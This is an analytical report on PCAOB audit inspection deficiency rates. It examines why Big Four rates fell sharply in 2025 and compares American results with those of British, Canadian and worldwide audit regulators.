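A little algebra shows what each measure can pick up. Let *m* be the share of companies whose accounts would contain a material misstatement if nobody audited them, *d* the chance that an audit misses it, and *s* the chance that somebody discovers it afterwards. The share of companies that restate is then roughly

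*m* × *d* × *s*

Good audits and worthless ones can produce the same restatement rate, because the rate also depends on how many companies start with a misstatement. If 10 percent of companies start with one, auditors miss a fifth of these, and half of the missed ones later come to light, 1 percent of companies restate. If only 2 percent start with a misstatement, but the auditors do nothing and miss them all, and half later come to light, the rate is also 1 percent.

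A deficiency finding is evidence about *d*. Doxey and colleagues answer that outsiders can't estimate *d* on its own, and that investors should care about *m* × *d*, the share of audited accounts that are wrong. They are right about investors deciding how far to trust published accounts in general. But a regulator that oversees auditors needs to know about *d*, and nobody observes *m* × *d* directly either, because restatements reveal only the errors that someone found.

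Doxey and colleagues also tested what the people who hire auditors want. They asked 17 audit committee members to choose between two imaginary audit teams, twelve times each. The teams differed in six respects, including PCAOB results, experience and how many of their last ten opinions had been accurate. Accuracy influenced the choices most, and good communication came so close behind that the difference was not statistically significant. The preference makes sense, but the participants received the accuracy scores as given. In real life nobody has such a score, which is why people look at inspection results in the first place. (In separate interviews, 19 of 20 committee members called audit quality in the market strong. Choosing and overseeing the auditor is their own job.)

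### Do findings agree with other measures?

If findings were mostly noise, they should be unrelated to other signs of a bad audit. Aobdia (2019) used confidential data to test this in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, comparing fifteen academic measures of audit quality with two verdicts on individual audits, one from PCAOB inspectors and one from the audit firms' own internal inspectors.

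Three of the fifteen measures were significantly related to both verdicts: whether the company restated its accounts, whether it had reached or just beaten zero profit, and the audit fee. Researchers treat profit at or just above zero as a warning sign because managers have a strong motive to turn a small loss into a small gain. Seven measures were related to only one verdict, and five to neither.

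In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, an earlier version of the study, Aobdia examined 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, of which 27 percent had a finding. The published version's methods and figures may differ. A restatement raised the probability of a finding by 11 percent, and reaching or just beating zero profit raised it by 7 percent, apparently meaning percentage points. All the public measures together explained only 6 to 15 percent of the variation in whether an audit had a finding.

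Aobdia found that audits were more likely to be deficient when the auditor had warned that the company might not survive another year. Earlier studies had taken such warnings as a sign of a good, tough audit. One explanation is that auditors feel safer from lawsuits once they have given the warning, and so do less work. Another is that failing companies keep poor records, which makes them harder to audit.

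So findings and restatements are related, but weakly. We would expect a weak relation even if the inspectors were always right, because a restatement depends on the company's honesty and on later discovery as well as on the audit. But even a weak relation is awkward for the profession's argument. Doxey and colleagues cite Aobdia's work as evidence that restatements are a good measure of audit quality. Part of that evidence is that restatements go together with inspection findings, so anyone who relies on it has to accept that the findings are informative too.

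Restatements and deficiency rates have not always moved in the same direction. The Center for Audit Quality counted 858 restatements in 2013 and 402 in 2022, and Hood (2026), in *Financial restatements drop 18%*, reports another large fall in 2025. Deficiency rates, however, rose between 2021 and 2022. CLS Blue Sky Blog calls restatements and inspection results two of the few objective measures of audit firms, which is a good reason to look at both.

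Aobdia's figures also suggest that most inspected audits with restatements had no finding. If 27 percent of inspected audits had a finding and a restatement added 11 points, then roughly 38 percent of those with restatements had one and 62 percent did not. Some of that 62 percent may have been careful audits in which a dishonest company fooled the auditor. In others, the inspectors may have been reviewing the audit of inventory when the error was in revenue.

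### What jurors make of a clean inspection

An auditor whose client's accounts turn out to be false may have to defend the audit in court. *PCAOB Inspections and Auditor Liability* (Grenier, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether passing an inspection helps. Jurors judged the auditor less negligent when the defence told them that the PCAOB had inspected the disputed audit and found no deficiency, because this made the firm's defence seem more credible. They judged the auditor more negligent when the plaintiff introduced a PCAOB criticism of the firm's overall quality controls, whether or not the disputed audit had passed inspection.

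A clean inspection deserves some weight in a negligence case, since both the case and the inspection concern the auditor's work. How much weight depends on whether the inspectors reviewed the part of the audit that went wrong. It is unclear how often a real jury would hear about a clean inspection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the inspection process privileged. Quality control criticisms become public if the firm fails to fix them, so plaintiffs may be able to use those more easily than defendants can use a clean result.

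## What deficiency rates measure, and why they fell in 2025

A deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A finding, and CLS Blue Sky Blog calls it the most widely used measure of an audit firm's performance. In 2025 the rate for the Big Four fell from 20 percent to 8 percent. Auditors may have improved a lot in a single year, or the way inspectors pick, judge or report on audits may have changed. The rate depends on all of these, so the fall alone doesn't show which one changed.

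### The rates since 2020

The figures up to 2023 come from Ho's *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), and those for the last two years come from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). Each inspection year mostly covers audits of the previous year's accounts.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
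|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

Two long-run averages give a rough idea of deficiency rates in earlier years. Aobdia's is 27 percent for 2003 to 2012, and Teitelbaum's count implies 31 percent for annually inspected US firms from 2009 to 2022.

The Big Four's 8 percent deficiency rate in 2025 looks less unusual compared with 2020 than with 2023. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that Deloitte had 2 deficient audits out of 53 in 2020, slightly better than its 2025 result. The exception may be the bad years in between, which the PCAOB staff connected with the pandemic.

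The staff have published two deficiency rates for all firms in 2024. The first, 39 percent, was an estimate given in March 2025. Some inspections were not final, so the staff included audits they expected to end up in Part I.A. In October 2026 they gave 38 percent. They also lowered the 2024 rates for small US firms outside the global networks, from 56 to 53 percent, and for non-US members of the networks, from 26 to 24 percent. Those two changes are enough to lower the total by a point, and they seem to explain the difference.

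Jha also gives the rates by type of firm.

| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Six US members of global networks (the Big Four, BDO, Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| US firms outside the networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

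Only the non-US members of the networks got worse, and their rise is probably not a real change. Two points come to a handful of audits, and if the staff's first estimate for 2024 had stood, there would have been no rise at all. What needs explaining is that their rate didn't fall, since they share brands with the American firms and the same board inspects them. (Audit regulators around the world also reported a slightly higher rate in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.)

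The board reports separately on the auditors of broker-dealers. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the broker-dealer audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The 23 percent figure in the first table excludes these audits.

The rate for all firms can change when the mix of inspected firms changes. The Big Four audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the US stock market by value, but they supplied only a third of the audits inspected in 2025. The rate for all other firms fell from about 47 percent to about 30 percent. Part of that drop could come from a change in which firms were inspected, because the board inspects a different set of small firms each year.

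### The areas that keep coming up

Inspectors find more deficiencies in the audit of revenue than anywhere else, partly because they look at revenue most often. The table shows the combined counts for the Big Four from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), and from the Deloitte report.

| Area | 2023: deficient, of those reviewed | 2024 | 2025 |
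|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 25 of 164 | 20 of 179 | 8 of 185 |
| Inventory | 8 of 70 | 4 of 58 | 2 of 74 |
| Business combinations | 7 of 42 | 4 of 42 | 1 of 44 |

The PCAOB staff's list of recurring problems also includes investment securities, long-lived assets, goodwill, and the allowance for credit losses, which is the money a bank sets aside for loans that may go bad. Most of these depend on estimates. The staff suspect that auditors sometimes anchor on the company's own estimate and give too much weight to evidence that supports it.

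The other recurring problem is internal control. In both 2024 and 2025, more than half of the citations in Part I.A of the Big Four's reports were to AS 2201, the standard on auditing a company's controls. In a typical case, the control is a manager's review of an estimate, and the auditor confirms that the manager approved the estimate but doesn't find out what the manager checked. Two of EY's three deficient audits in 2025 had this fault. One concerned the data behind an insurer's actuarial valuation, and the other concerned the budgets a consumer company used to estimate what it owed customers in sales incentives.

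### Why the rate is not the share of bad audits

The board warns in every report that the audits it selects are not a representative sample of the firm's work. Suppose a firm's auditors fall short in 30 percent of its 100 risky audits and 5 percent of its other 900. Then 7.5 percent of all its audits are deficient, but if the board inspected only the risky ones, 30 percent of its sample would be.

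If inspectors choose 48 risky audits and 12 at random from the whole firm, they should expect about 15 of the 60 to be deficient, a rate of 26 percent. If they choose 30 risky audits and 30 random ones the next year, they should expect about 11, or 19 percent. The rate drops by seven points even though the auditors' work has not changed.

The deficiency rate also depends on how much of each audit inspectors review, because a single failure puts the whole audit in Part I.A. If each area of an audit has a 5 percent chance of being deficient, and the areas are independent, inspectors who review three areas will find a problem in 14 percent of audits. Reviewing only two lowers that to 10 percent.

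Inspectors must also decide whether a gap is serious enough for Part I.A. EY's third deficient audit in 2025 was of a technology company that had recorded no tax on certain foreign profits, saying it meant to keep the money abroad indefinitely. The auditors asked managers about their plans for reinvesting the money but did nothing else to check those plans. The inspectors thought this left the audit opinion without enough support. A more lenient inspector might have accepted the managers' answer or treated the gap as minor.

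Where inspectors draw the line between serious and minor deficiencies could affect many audits. Among randomly chosen audits, 67 percent had at least one deficiency in 2023 and 76 percent in 2024, according to the PCAOB staff. Yet the staff expected the share with deficiencies serious enough for Part I.A to fall by about half. Auditors may have made fewer serious mistakes and more minor ones, or inspectors may have become less likely to call a mistake serious. Inspectors may also have found more minor breaches because in 2024 they began carrying out certain procedures on every audit they reviewed.

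The board also cautions that its results are "not necessarily comparable over time or among firms", though its staff compare them every year. The Center for Audit Quality gives a similar warning, but EY, whose rate improved most, describes its 2025 result as its best ever.

### Was EY just lucky?

EY's deficiency rate varies considerably from year to year. Inspectors found deficiencies in 12 of 56 EY audits in the 2021 inspection and in 25 of 54 in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections*. They found deficiencies in 22 of 59 audits in 2023, 18 of 64 in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025.

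Inspectors found 3 of the 64 EY audits they reviewed deficient, or 4.7 percent. If the chance that an EY audit chosen by the inspectors is deficient were 13.1 percent, they would find three or fewer deficient audits in 64 only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 1.0 percent, they would find three or more only 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 1 to 13 percent. PwC's rate of 9 percent (6 of 64) is well inside that interval, so these figures don't show that EY did better audits than PwC.

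The same calculation for 18 of 64 gives an interval of about 18 to 41 percent. The two intervals don't overlap, which suggests that the difference isn't due to luck.

A more direct test looks at both years together. Inspectors reviewed 128 EY audits over the two years and found 21 deficient. If nothing had changed between the years, those 21 would have fallen into the two groups of 64 at random. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways of choosing *k* things from *n*. The chance that 2025 would get three or fewer of the 21 is the sum, for *k* from 0 to 3, of

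C(64, *k*) × C(64, 21 − *k*) / C(128, 21)

which comes to 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,600. Counting an equally lopsided result in the other direction as well makes it about 1 in 1,800.

CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds at 1 in 6,000. The writer had the AI model Claude do the calculation and then checked it. A common approximation gives nearly the same figure if it counts only falls. For the Big Four together, whose total fell from 50 of 255 to 20 of 256, the blog puts the odds at 1 in 14,000.

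All these odds are somewhat exaggerated. EY was picked because it had the biggest fall of the four, and allowing for that changes the odds from 1 in 1,800 to about 1 in 450. The test also treats audits as independent, but auditors at one firm share templates and training, so a single bad template can cause deficiencies in several audits.

The declines at the other three firms are less clear, and none is convincing on its own. Their combined deficiency rate fell from 32 of 191 audits to 17 of 192. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between 2 and 3 percent of the time.

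Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the fall at EY and an unlikely one for the fall across the whole group. But the test only counts against the possibility that inspectors happened to select better audits while overall audit quality and the inspection rules stayed the same. It would give the same result if EY had greatly improved its audits or if inspectors had stopped reporting half the deficiencies they saw.

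### Did the inspectors choose easier audits?

This seems unlikely at the Big Four. In both 2024 and 2025, inspectors chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random at each firm, and the target team chose the remaining three or four. The reports also give the number of deficient audits among those chosen by risk, so readers can calculate separate rates for that group and the rest.

| How inspectors chose the audit (Big Four) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
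|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | 47 of 171 (27%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |
| At random, or by the target team | 12 of 59 (20%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The results for random audits also improved, from 5 to 1. They should have stayed as bad as before if inspectors had just begun picking easier audits and labeling them risk-based, but the drop is too small to prove anything by itself.

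The randomly selected audits also come closest to measuring firms' ordinary work. Inspectors reviewed 48 of them at the Big Four in 2025 and found at most one deficient, which is consistent with a true deficiency rate as high as about 11 percent. Each firm has too few to estimate its own rate well. None of EY's 12 was deficient, but that could happen even if one in five of all its audits were.

The inspectors also did not move to easier parts of the audit. They reviewed revenue slightly more often in 2025 than in 2024, and reviews of the five areas they inspected most at each firm totaled 393, up from 385. They may still have read less within each area, which the published counts don't measure.

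The Big Four had fewer deficient audits in 2025, and each drew fewer citations on average. Part I.A of their 2024 results cites auditing standards 196 times for 50 deficient audits, or about four times per audit. The 2025 results have 47 citations for 20 audits, or a little over two per audit. This counts against the idea that inspectors became more lenient simply by putting only the worst audits in Part I.A, because the average number of citations per audit should then have risen. The decline is consistent with better auditing, but also with inspectors or the board dropping individual criticisms across all audits.

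### Kramer's suspicions

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, set out the case for suspicion on CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026. Kramer thinks some improvement was likely but finds this much implausible. Extending the trend of the previous three years would have given the Big Four a deficiency rate of 17 percent in 2025, or 14 percent leaving out 2022. One would also expect progress to slow as the rate approached zero, but it sped up.

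The trend is the weaker part of Kramer's argument. It rests on two or three data points, too few for a good forecast, and starts close to the peak. A series starting in 2020 would show the rate doubling and then coming back down.

The dates on the reports are harder to explain. The previous year's four reports were all dated 26 February 2025. This time the reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, and the board released all four together in August. Kramer considers whether new board members needed time to learn the job, but notes that they were evidently ready to approve two reports in May. Kramer also doubts that slow work by the staff caused such a long delay.

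Kramer sees two remaining explanations. The board may have removed findings after the firms objected to the drafts, or the SEC may have overturned some under Rule 140. Kramer thinks the first is more likely, because a Rule 140 request normally leads to a redacted report while the SEC decides, and no redacted report appeared.

Kramer acknowledges that no one can prove much of this, writing that it "requires piling one speculation on top of another", but adds that attributing the whole fall to four firms transforming their audits at the same time seems even more speculative.

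The dates fit the theory for EY, whose report came last and whose rate fell furthest. They fit less well for PwC, whose report came three weeks after Deloitte's and KPMG's but whose rate fell by fewer points than either firm's. A late report also doesn't show that the firm's objections succeeded, because failed objections take up the board's time too.

Kramer wrote before the PCAOB published its rates for other types of firm, which complicate the idea that the board favoured the largest and most influential firms. Annually inspected US firms outside the global networks have much less influence, yet their rate fell from 52 to 18 percent. If the board or its inspectors were lenient with anyone, it seems to have been with American firms of every size. It is less obvious why they would have left out the networks' non-US members.

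### What the firms say, and when they said it

EY told Ho and Flook that its result was the "direct result" of spending $1 billion on technology and staff. In *Our commitment to audit quality*, EY's leaders also mention more standardized methods and doing more of the work early, so that less piles up at year-end. EY's Richard Jackson told CFO Dive, "We previously were at a rate that we believed was unacceptable." Deloitte credits, among other things, an approach it describes as led by people and powered by AI.

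These accounts are plausible but self-serving, and none of them separates the effects of the different changes. A firm with EY's record in 2022 and 2023 had good reason to overhaul its audits and plenty of room to improve. A year earlier, the PCAOB staff had credited the 2024 improvement at the larger firms to some of the more routine changes: more work in person, better training of junior staff, closer supervision and stronger head-office support. But a billion-dollar investment at EY can't explain why the rate also fell by more than a third at small American firms.

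The timing is the best evidence in the firms' favor. On 25 September 2025 George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, announced that preliminary results for the six largest firms were better than in 2024. Inspections were still under way, but Botic told Ho that the board could say "with certainty" that it expected the rate to fall again.

Six days later EY forecast a deficiency rate below 10 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). A firm can make a good guess at its rate from its comment forms. With 64 audits, a rate below 10 percent means at most six deficient audits.

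The new chair and most of the new board took office in February 2026 or later. If EY's forecast reflected the comment forms it had received by October, the count had already fallen from 18 to six or fewer before they arrived. A fall to six would happen by luck only about once in 86 times. In that case, the new board could have removed at most three audits, which would cut the published rate from 9 percent to 5 but account for only a small part of the improvement.

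However, EY may have based its forecast partly on objections that it expected to win. The timing is also weak evidence about the inspectors themselves, who did their work in 2025 while Congress was considering whether to abolish the PCAOB. The House passed a bill that would have done so, but the Senate removed the provision. Inspectors facing that threat might have hesitated over borderline findings, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

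In October 2026 the PCAOB published its staff's update on the 2025 inspections. Kramer had complained that the board had not explained the improvement, whereas a staff study had accompanied the previous year's reports. The update confirmed the rates but did not establish why they fell. Jha reports that the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results".

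### What would tell the explanations apart

On the public evidence, a change in how audits were selected for inspection is unlikely to explain the fall in deficiency rates, and the SEC probably had little to do with it. Better audits and softer inspection are both still plausible explanations, and they could have happened together. The timing favours better audits at EY. But rates fell widely among American firms, including those without large budgets, which makes some change in inspection harder to dismiss.

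| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| The firms did better audits | People who don't work for the PCAOB find fewer faults too. For example, the firms' internal reviewers find fewer deficiencies under unchanged criteria, and fewer of the companies later restate their 2024 accounts | Firms' own statements; restatements take years to emerge |
| Inspectors chose easier audits | The rate falls for audits chosen by risk but not for random ones | It fell for both at the Big Four |
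| Inspectors became more lenient | Inspectors who reread files from 2023, without knowing the original result, now find fewer deficiencies | No results of such a test |
| The board dropped findings | Drafts list many more Part I.A audits than the final reports, and the gap is wider than in earlier years | Drafts are confidential |
| The SEC overturned findings | SEC decisions under Rule 140 on these reports | No redacted versions of the reports appeared |
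| Luck | Rates go back up in 2026 without any change in audits or inspections | Very unlikely for EY |

The audit committees of the Big Four's clients could now check one of these explanations, that the board removed findings from draft reports. Kramer points out that the law lets a firm show its clients the draft report, the comment forms and the firm's objections, and suggests that committees ask for them. A committee that found 12 deficient audits in EY's draft and three in the final version would know that the board had removed nine. If it found three in both, it would know that the board had removed none, though the inspectors might still have been lenient in the first place.

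Only the PCAOB can test whether its inspectors have become more lenient, because it has the old files and findings. It could give a few dozen of the old files to inspectors who had not seen them, mixed with recent files so that nobody could guess the expected results.

The next annual reports will be of limited help in explaining why deficiency rates fell. EY has said it expects to maintain its results in the 2026 inspection. Another low rate would make luck an even less likely explanation, but it could mean either that the firm had fixed its audits or that inspectors had lowered their standards.

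## Audit regulators outside the United States

The Big Four are networks of legally separate firms, and in most large economies a national regulator inspects the local members. Those regulators' findings could provide a check on the PCAOB's. If the same networks also did much better in British and Canadian inspections, that would support the view that the American firms really improved in 2025.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) and the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB) publish enough detail to try this. The table draws on the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) and CPAB's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

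| | PCAOB (US) | FRC (UK) | CPAB (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Nonprofit corporation under the SEC | Company limited by guarantee that reports to the business secretary | Nonprofit corporation that works with the securities commissions |
| How it chooses audits | Mostly by risk, some at random | By risk, market impact and priority sector, plus some lower-risk audits | By risk |
| Its verdict on an audit | Part I.A finding or none | One of four grades | Significant finding or none |
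| What it publishes | Each firm's findings, without the companies' names | Each large firm's results, and a list of inspected companies without their grades | Each firm's count of significant findings, since March 2026 |
| Latest rate of failing audits | 23% | 21% | 23% |

The agreement in the last row is mostly coincidence, because each regulator counts something different.

Other countries assign audit inspections to different kinds of bodies. In the Netherlands, the financial markets regulator, the AFM, also inspects auditors, and in Australia the company regulator, ASIC, does. Germany's audit regulator, APAS, is an office inside a federal agency under the economics ministry. In Japan, the accountants' own institute reviews audit firms, and a government board checks those reviews and can inspect the firms itself.

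### Britain's four grades

The FRC's *Key Findings and Good Practice Report* sets out four grades for the audits it inspects: good, limited improvements required, improvements required, and significant improvements required. The FRC counts the top two as positive results. In the 2025/26 inspection cycle, 92 of 116 audits received one of these, and three received the lowest grade, down from ten a year earlier.

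Grades can show a change that a plain deficiency rate would hide. At BDO's British firm, half the inspected audits fell short in both years. But four of them needed significant improvements in 2024/25 and only one did in 2025/26, when another six got the third grade, according to BDO's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026). A PCAOB-style rate would have been 50 percent both times. (The FRC was not much comforted, and called the firm's recurring findings unacceptable.)

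Like the PCAOB, the FRC mostly picks audits that look risky or matter most to the market. In 2025/26 it also sampled lower-risk audits at Britain's six largest firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups. If that finding is right, choosing risky audits inflates the published rates less than regulators usually warn. But the FRC inspected only 103 audits at those firms in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

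British investors can look up whether the FRC inspected a company's audit, but the law keeps the report on that audit confidential. In the United States, public inspection reports describe what went wrong in an audit without naming the company. The FRC published separate reports on the major firms from 2012 to 2025 and has now combined them into one annual review, according to its *Audit Supervision Reports*.

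The FRC inspects audits of listed companies, banks and certain insurers, and leaves most others to the accountants' professional bodies. At firms outside the largest six, it gave a positive grade to six of the 13 audits it inspected in 2025/26 (46 percent), while the professional bodies gave one to 92 percent of theirs. The FRC suggests that the audits it inspects are bigger and more complex, which probably explains part of the gap, and its sample is small. The history of American peer review also raises the question of whether the professional bodies are more lenient, which these figures can't settle.

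In 2019, after the contractor Carillion collapsed, the British government planned to replace the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) with a stronger statutory regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. In July 2026 the FRC was still the country's audit regulator.

### Canada sends the auditor back

CPAB calls a finding significant if the audit firm must do more work to support its opinion or make major changes to its approach. This is much like a Part I.A finding, but the follow-up is more extensive. CPAB expects the firm to do the missing work before the company's next quarterly report and to establish whether the accounts need correcting. The firm must also tell the company's audit committee what the inspectors found and how it responded.

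This may explain why Canadian findings lead to restatements much more often than American ones. CPAB counted four restatements resulting from its inspections in its latest annual report and seven in the one before. Its inspectors had significant findings in 58 files in 2024 and 2025 combined, which gives about 19 restatements per 100 deficient files, compared with 2.5 to 5.3 in the United States. The Canadian rate is approximate because some restatements came from the previous year's inspections, but using the 75 deficient files from 2023 and 2024 still gives about 15 per 100. Canadian inspectors may have a higher bar for a finding, or the companies they pick may keep worse accounts, but the simplest explanation is that people find more errors when they are required to look for them.

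CPAB had significant findings in 27 of the 120 files it inspected in 2025. At the four largest firms, the rate rose from 12 percent (8 of 65 files) to 16 percent (10 of 62), an increase of only two files. At the firms that CPAB doesn't inspect every year, 13 of 27 files had significant findings.

Until March 2026, the Canadian public saw only inspection totals for groups of firms. Publishing each firm's results required changes to the law and to the rules of the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB). CPAB (2026) called the first reports a significant milestone. Each report lists the areas inspected, the number of significant findings in each area, and the firm's response, according to CPAB's *Our Regulatory Reporting*.

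In the press, *Big Four accounting firm Deloitte Canada comes out on top* (Ellis, 2026) used the reports to rank the firms, putting Deloitte first with 1 deficient file out of 13, followed by PwC with 2 of 14, EY with 2 of 11, and KPMG with 5 of 24. These samples are far too small to support a ranking. If Deloitte and KPMG were equally good and inspectors found six deficient files between them, chance alone would give Deloitte one or none about 30 percent of the time.

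### The worldwide figures

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its 56 members every year. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) covers audits of listed entities by member firms of the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton networks. Regulators reported on 836 of these audits, and 292 (35 percent) had at least one finding.

The rate was 47 percent in 2014, when IFIAR began tracking it. It fell to 43 percent in the next survey, according to FM magazine's *International audit regulators seek faster improvement* (2016). It then fell to 42 percent in 2016 and 40 percent in 2017, according to the magazine's *Global audit inspection findings show modest improvement*. It was 30 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2022. It has risen every year since, to 32, 34 and now 35 percent.

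IFIAR has set the networks three targets. The first two, each based on a subset of regulators, were to go from 39 percent in 2015 to 29 percent by 2019, and from 32 percent in 2019 to 24 percent by 2023. The current target covers all the regulators in the survey and is to go from 32 percent in 2023 to 24 percent by 2027. This is the same reduction the networks were set in the 2019 target, and so far the percentage has risen.

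The latest increase, from 34 to 35 percent, may not mean much. For most topics that don't concern a particular number in the accounts, such as what auditors tell the audit committee, IFIAR counts any departure from auditing standards as a finding. Inspectors found fault with what auditors told the committee in 24 audits in the 2024 survey and 79 in the 2025 survey. If just 11 of the additional 55 audits had no other findings, they would account for the whole increase.

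Inspectors also seem to have looked at more topics per audit. They checked the work on related-party transactions (deals with the company's own directors, owners or affiliates) in 523 audits, up from 200, and the work on fraud in 714, up from 463. IFIAR says no change in reporting has significantly influenced its results so far, which is hard to reconcile with such large increases. But these increases can't explain the earlier rise from 26 to 34 percent.

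The survey also covers only inspection reports issued up to June 2025, and about nine in ten of the audits were of 2023 or 2024 accounts. The PCAOB's low 2025 rates for the big American firms came out a year too late to be included, so the worldwide rise and the American fall don't contradict each other.

### Why the rates don't make a league table

The PCAOB put Deloitte's failure to ask one American audit committee about fraud risks in Part I.B, which doesn't count toward its deficiency rate, but the failure would be a finding under IFIAR's definition. In Britain, an audit with one such fault might well be graded "limited improvements required", which the FRC counts as a positive result. Many British audits with findings still get one of the top two grades. In 2025/26, the FRC's inspectors had findings in 49 percent of the audits where they reviewed impairment (the writing down of assets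 that have lost value), but they graded only 21 percent of all audits below the top two.

American inspectors can also find fault with an auditor's separate opinion on internal controls, which British and Canadian rules don't require auditors to give. Many of the Big Four's Part I.A findings concern those controls.

The regulators also inspect different mixes of firms. The Big Four performed about two thirds of the audits that the FRC inspected, half of CPAB's and a third of the PCAOB's. Smaller firms do worse in all three countries. If the FRC had split its inspections evenly between the six largest firms and the rest, and each group's failure rate had stayed the same, its overall failure rate would have been about 35 percent instead of 21 percent.

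IFIAR adds that most regulators don't inspect every network's local firm each year, and that some choose audits for reasons other than risk. An outsider with each country's data could adjust for some of this, but few countries provide it. Of the 41 regulators that report publicly on individual audits, 33 don't name the audit firm, seven name only the firm, and one names both the firm and the audited company. Sixteen regulators grade audit files, as the FRC does, but only two publish the grades.

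### Two inspectors at the same firm

A fairer way to compare two regulators is to look at a firm they both inspect. Some Canadian companies also sell shares in the United States, so both CPAB and the PCAOB oversee their auditors.

The PCAOB and CPAB can report very different results for audits in Canada. The PCAOB found 5 of 10 audits deficient at KPMG Canada in 2023 (Ellis, 2025, *In detailed report, PCAOB finds deficiencies in half of KPMG Canada audits*), up from 44 percent in its previous inspection (PCAOB, 2024). CPAB, by contrast, had significant findings in 10 of the 63 files it inspected at Canada's Big Four in 2023, and in 5 of 24 at KPMG in 2025.

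The regulators probably inspected different audits, so this doesn't show that one is stricter about the same work. All ten KPMG audits in the PCAOB's sample included an opinion on internal controls. Companies with American listings also tend to be larger and more complicated than the average Canadian company.

More recently the two regulators have agreed. Ellis (2026) reports in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* that in 2025 the PCAOB found nothing seriously wrong in five audits at Deloitte Canada or three at De Visser Gray, a small Vancouver firm. CPAB's results for both firms were also good. But this is a very weak test, because a firm that fails one audit in five would still get through five inspections without a finding about a third of the time.

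BDO is better evidence that inspection results measure something real. Its American firm had a 34 percent deficiency rate in 2025, as Ho and Flook reported, against 8 percent for the Big Four. Its British firm fell short in 7 of 14 audits, while none of the British Big Four did so in more than two of about 20. These are separate firms, inspected by separate regulators with different rules, and both came out far behind the same competitors. (BDO may of course have clients that are harder to audit in both countries.)

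The networks apparently did not improve elsewhere when their American firms did. The British Big Four did about as well as the year before, the Canadian firms did slightly worse, and the PCAOB's own rate for the networks' members outside the United States did not fall. The British firms already had little room to improve, and the Canadian numbers are small. But if the American results had come from software or methods shared across a network, some improvement abroad would be expected. The cause of the 2025 results was probably specific to the United States, and could lie with either the American firms or the people inspecting them.

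### Access to Chinese audits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the PCAOB inspect foreign firms that audit American-listed companies, just as it inspects American firms. In practice, inspectors need the foreign government's permission, and several governments refused it for years. Researchers have since used those refusals to test whether inspection improves audits. China's refusal was the most important. In 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong.

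By then Congress had passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which banned U.S. trading in a company's securities if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut that to two years. About 200 China-based companies were at risk, according to Mayer Brown's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Audit Firms* (2022).

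The PCAOB signed an agreement on inspection access with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB (2022), Erica Williams, its chair at the time, called the agreement only a first step and said inspectors had to test it before the board decided in December whether access was complete. They tested it in Hong Kong from September to November. China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection US listed Chinese firms audit records*.

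The inspectors had sole discretion over what to examine. They first chose three companies' audits at one firm and two at another. They then added one engagement at each firm in which it had worked for another lead auditor, and one more after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork, according to the PCAOB. Seven of the eight had deficiencies, as Nicodemus reported for Compliance Week. One can't conclude much about Chinese auditing from eight hand-picked audits, but the results are some evidence that the access was real. If officials had removed anything awkward from the files or steered the inspectors towards the best work, the inspectors would probably have found fewer deficiencies.

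In December 2022 the board withdrew its two determinations. It said the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created" through the threat of delisting, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms*. Canada's experience suggests the board was right. CPAB has no agreement with the Chinese authorities. In 2025 it asked to see the papers of one auditor in China that had worked on part of a Canadian company's audit. It was refused and could not complete its review of that audit.

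Access also allowed the PCAOB to punish Chinese firms. In November 2023 it settled cases against three of them, and the SEC's chair confirmed that access had continued for a second year (Gensler, 2023, *Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms*). From 2022 to 2025, firms outside the United States accounted for 66 of the board's 134 enforcement actions over audits, according to Cornerstone Research.

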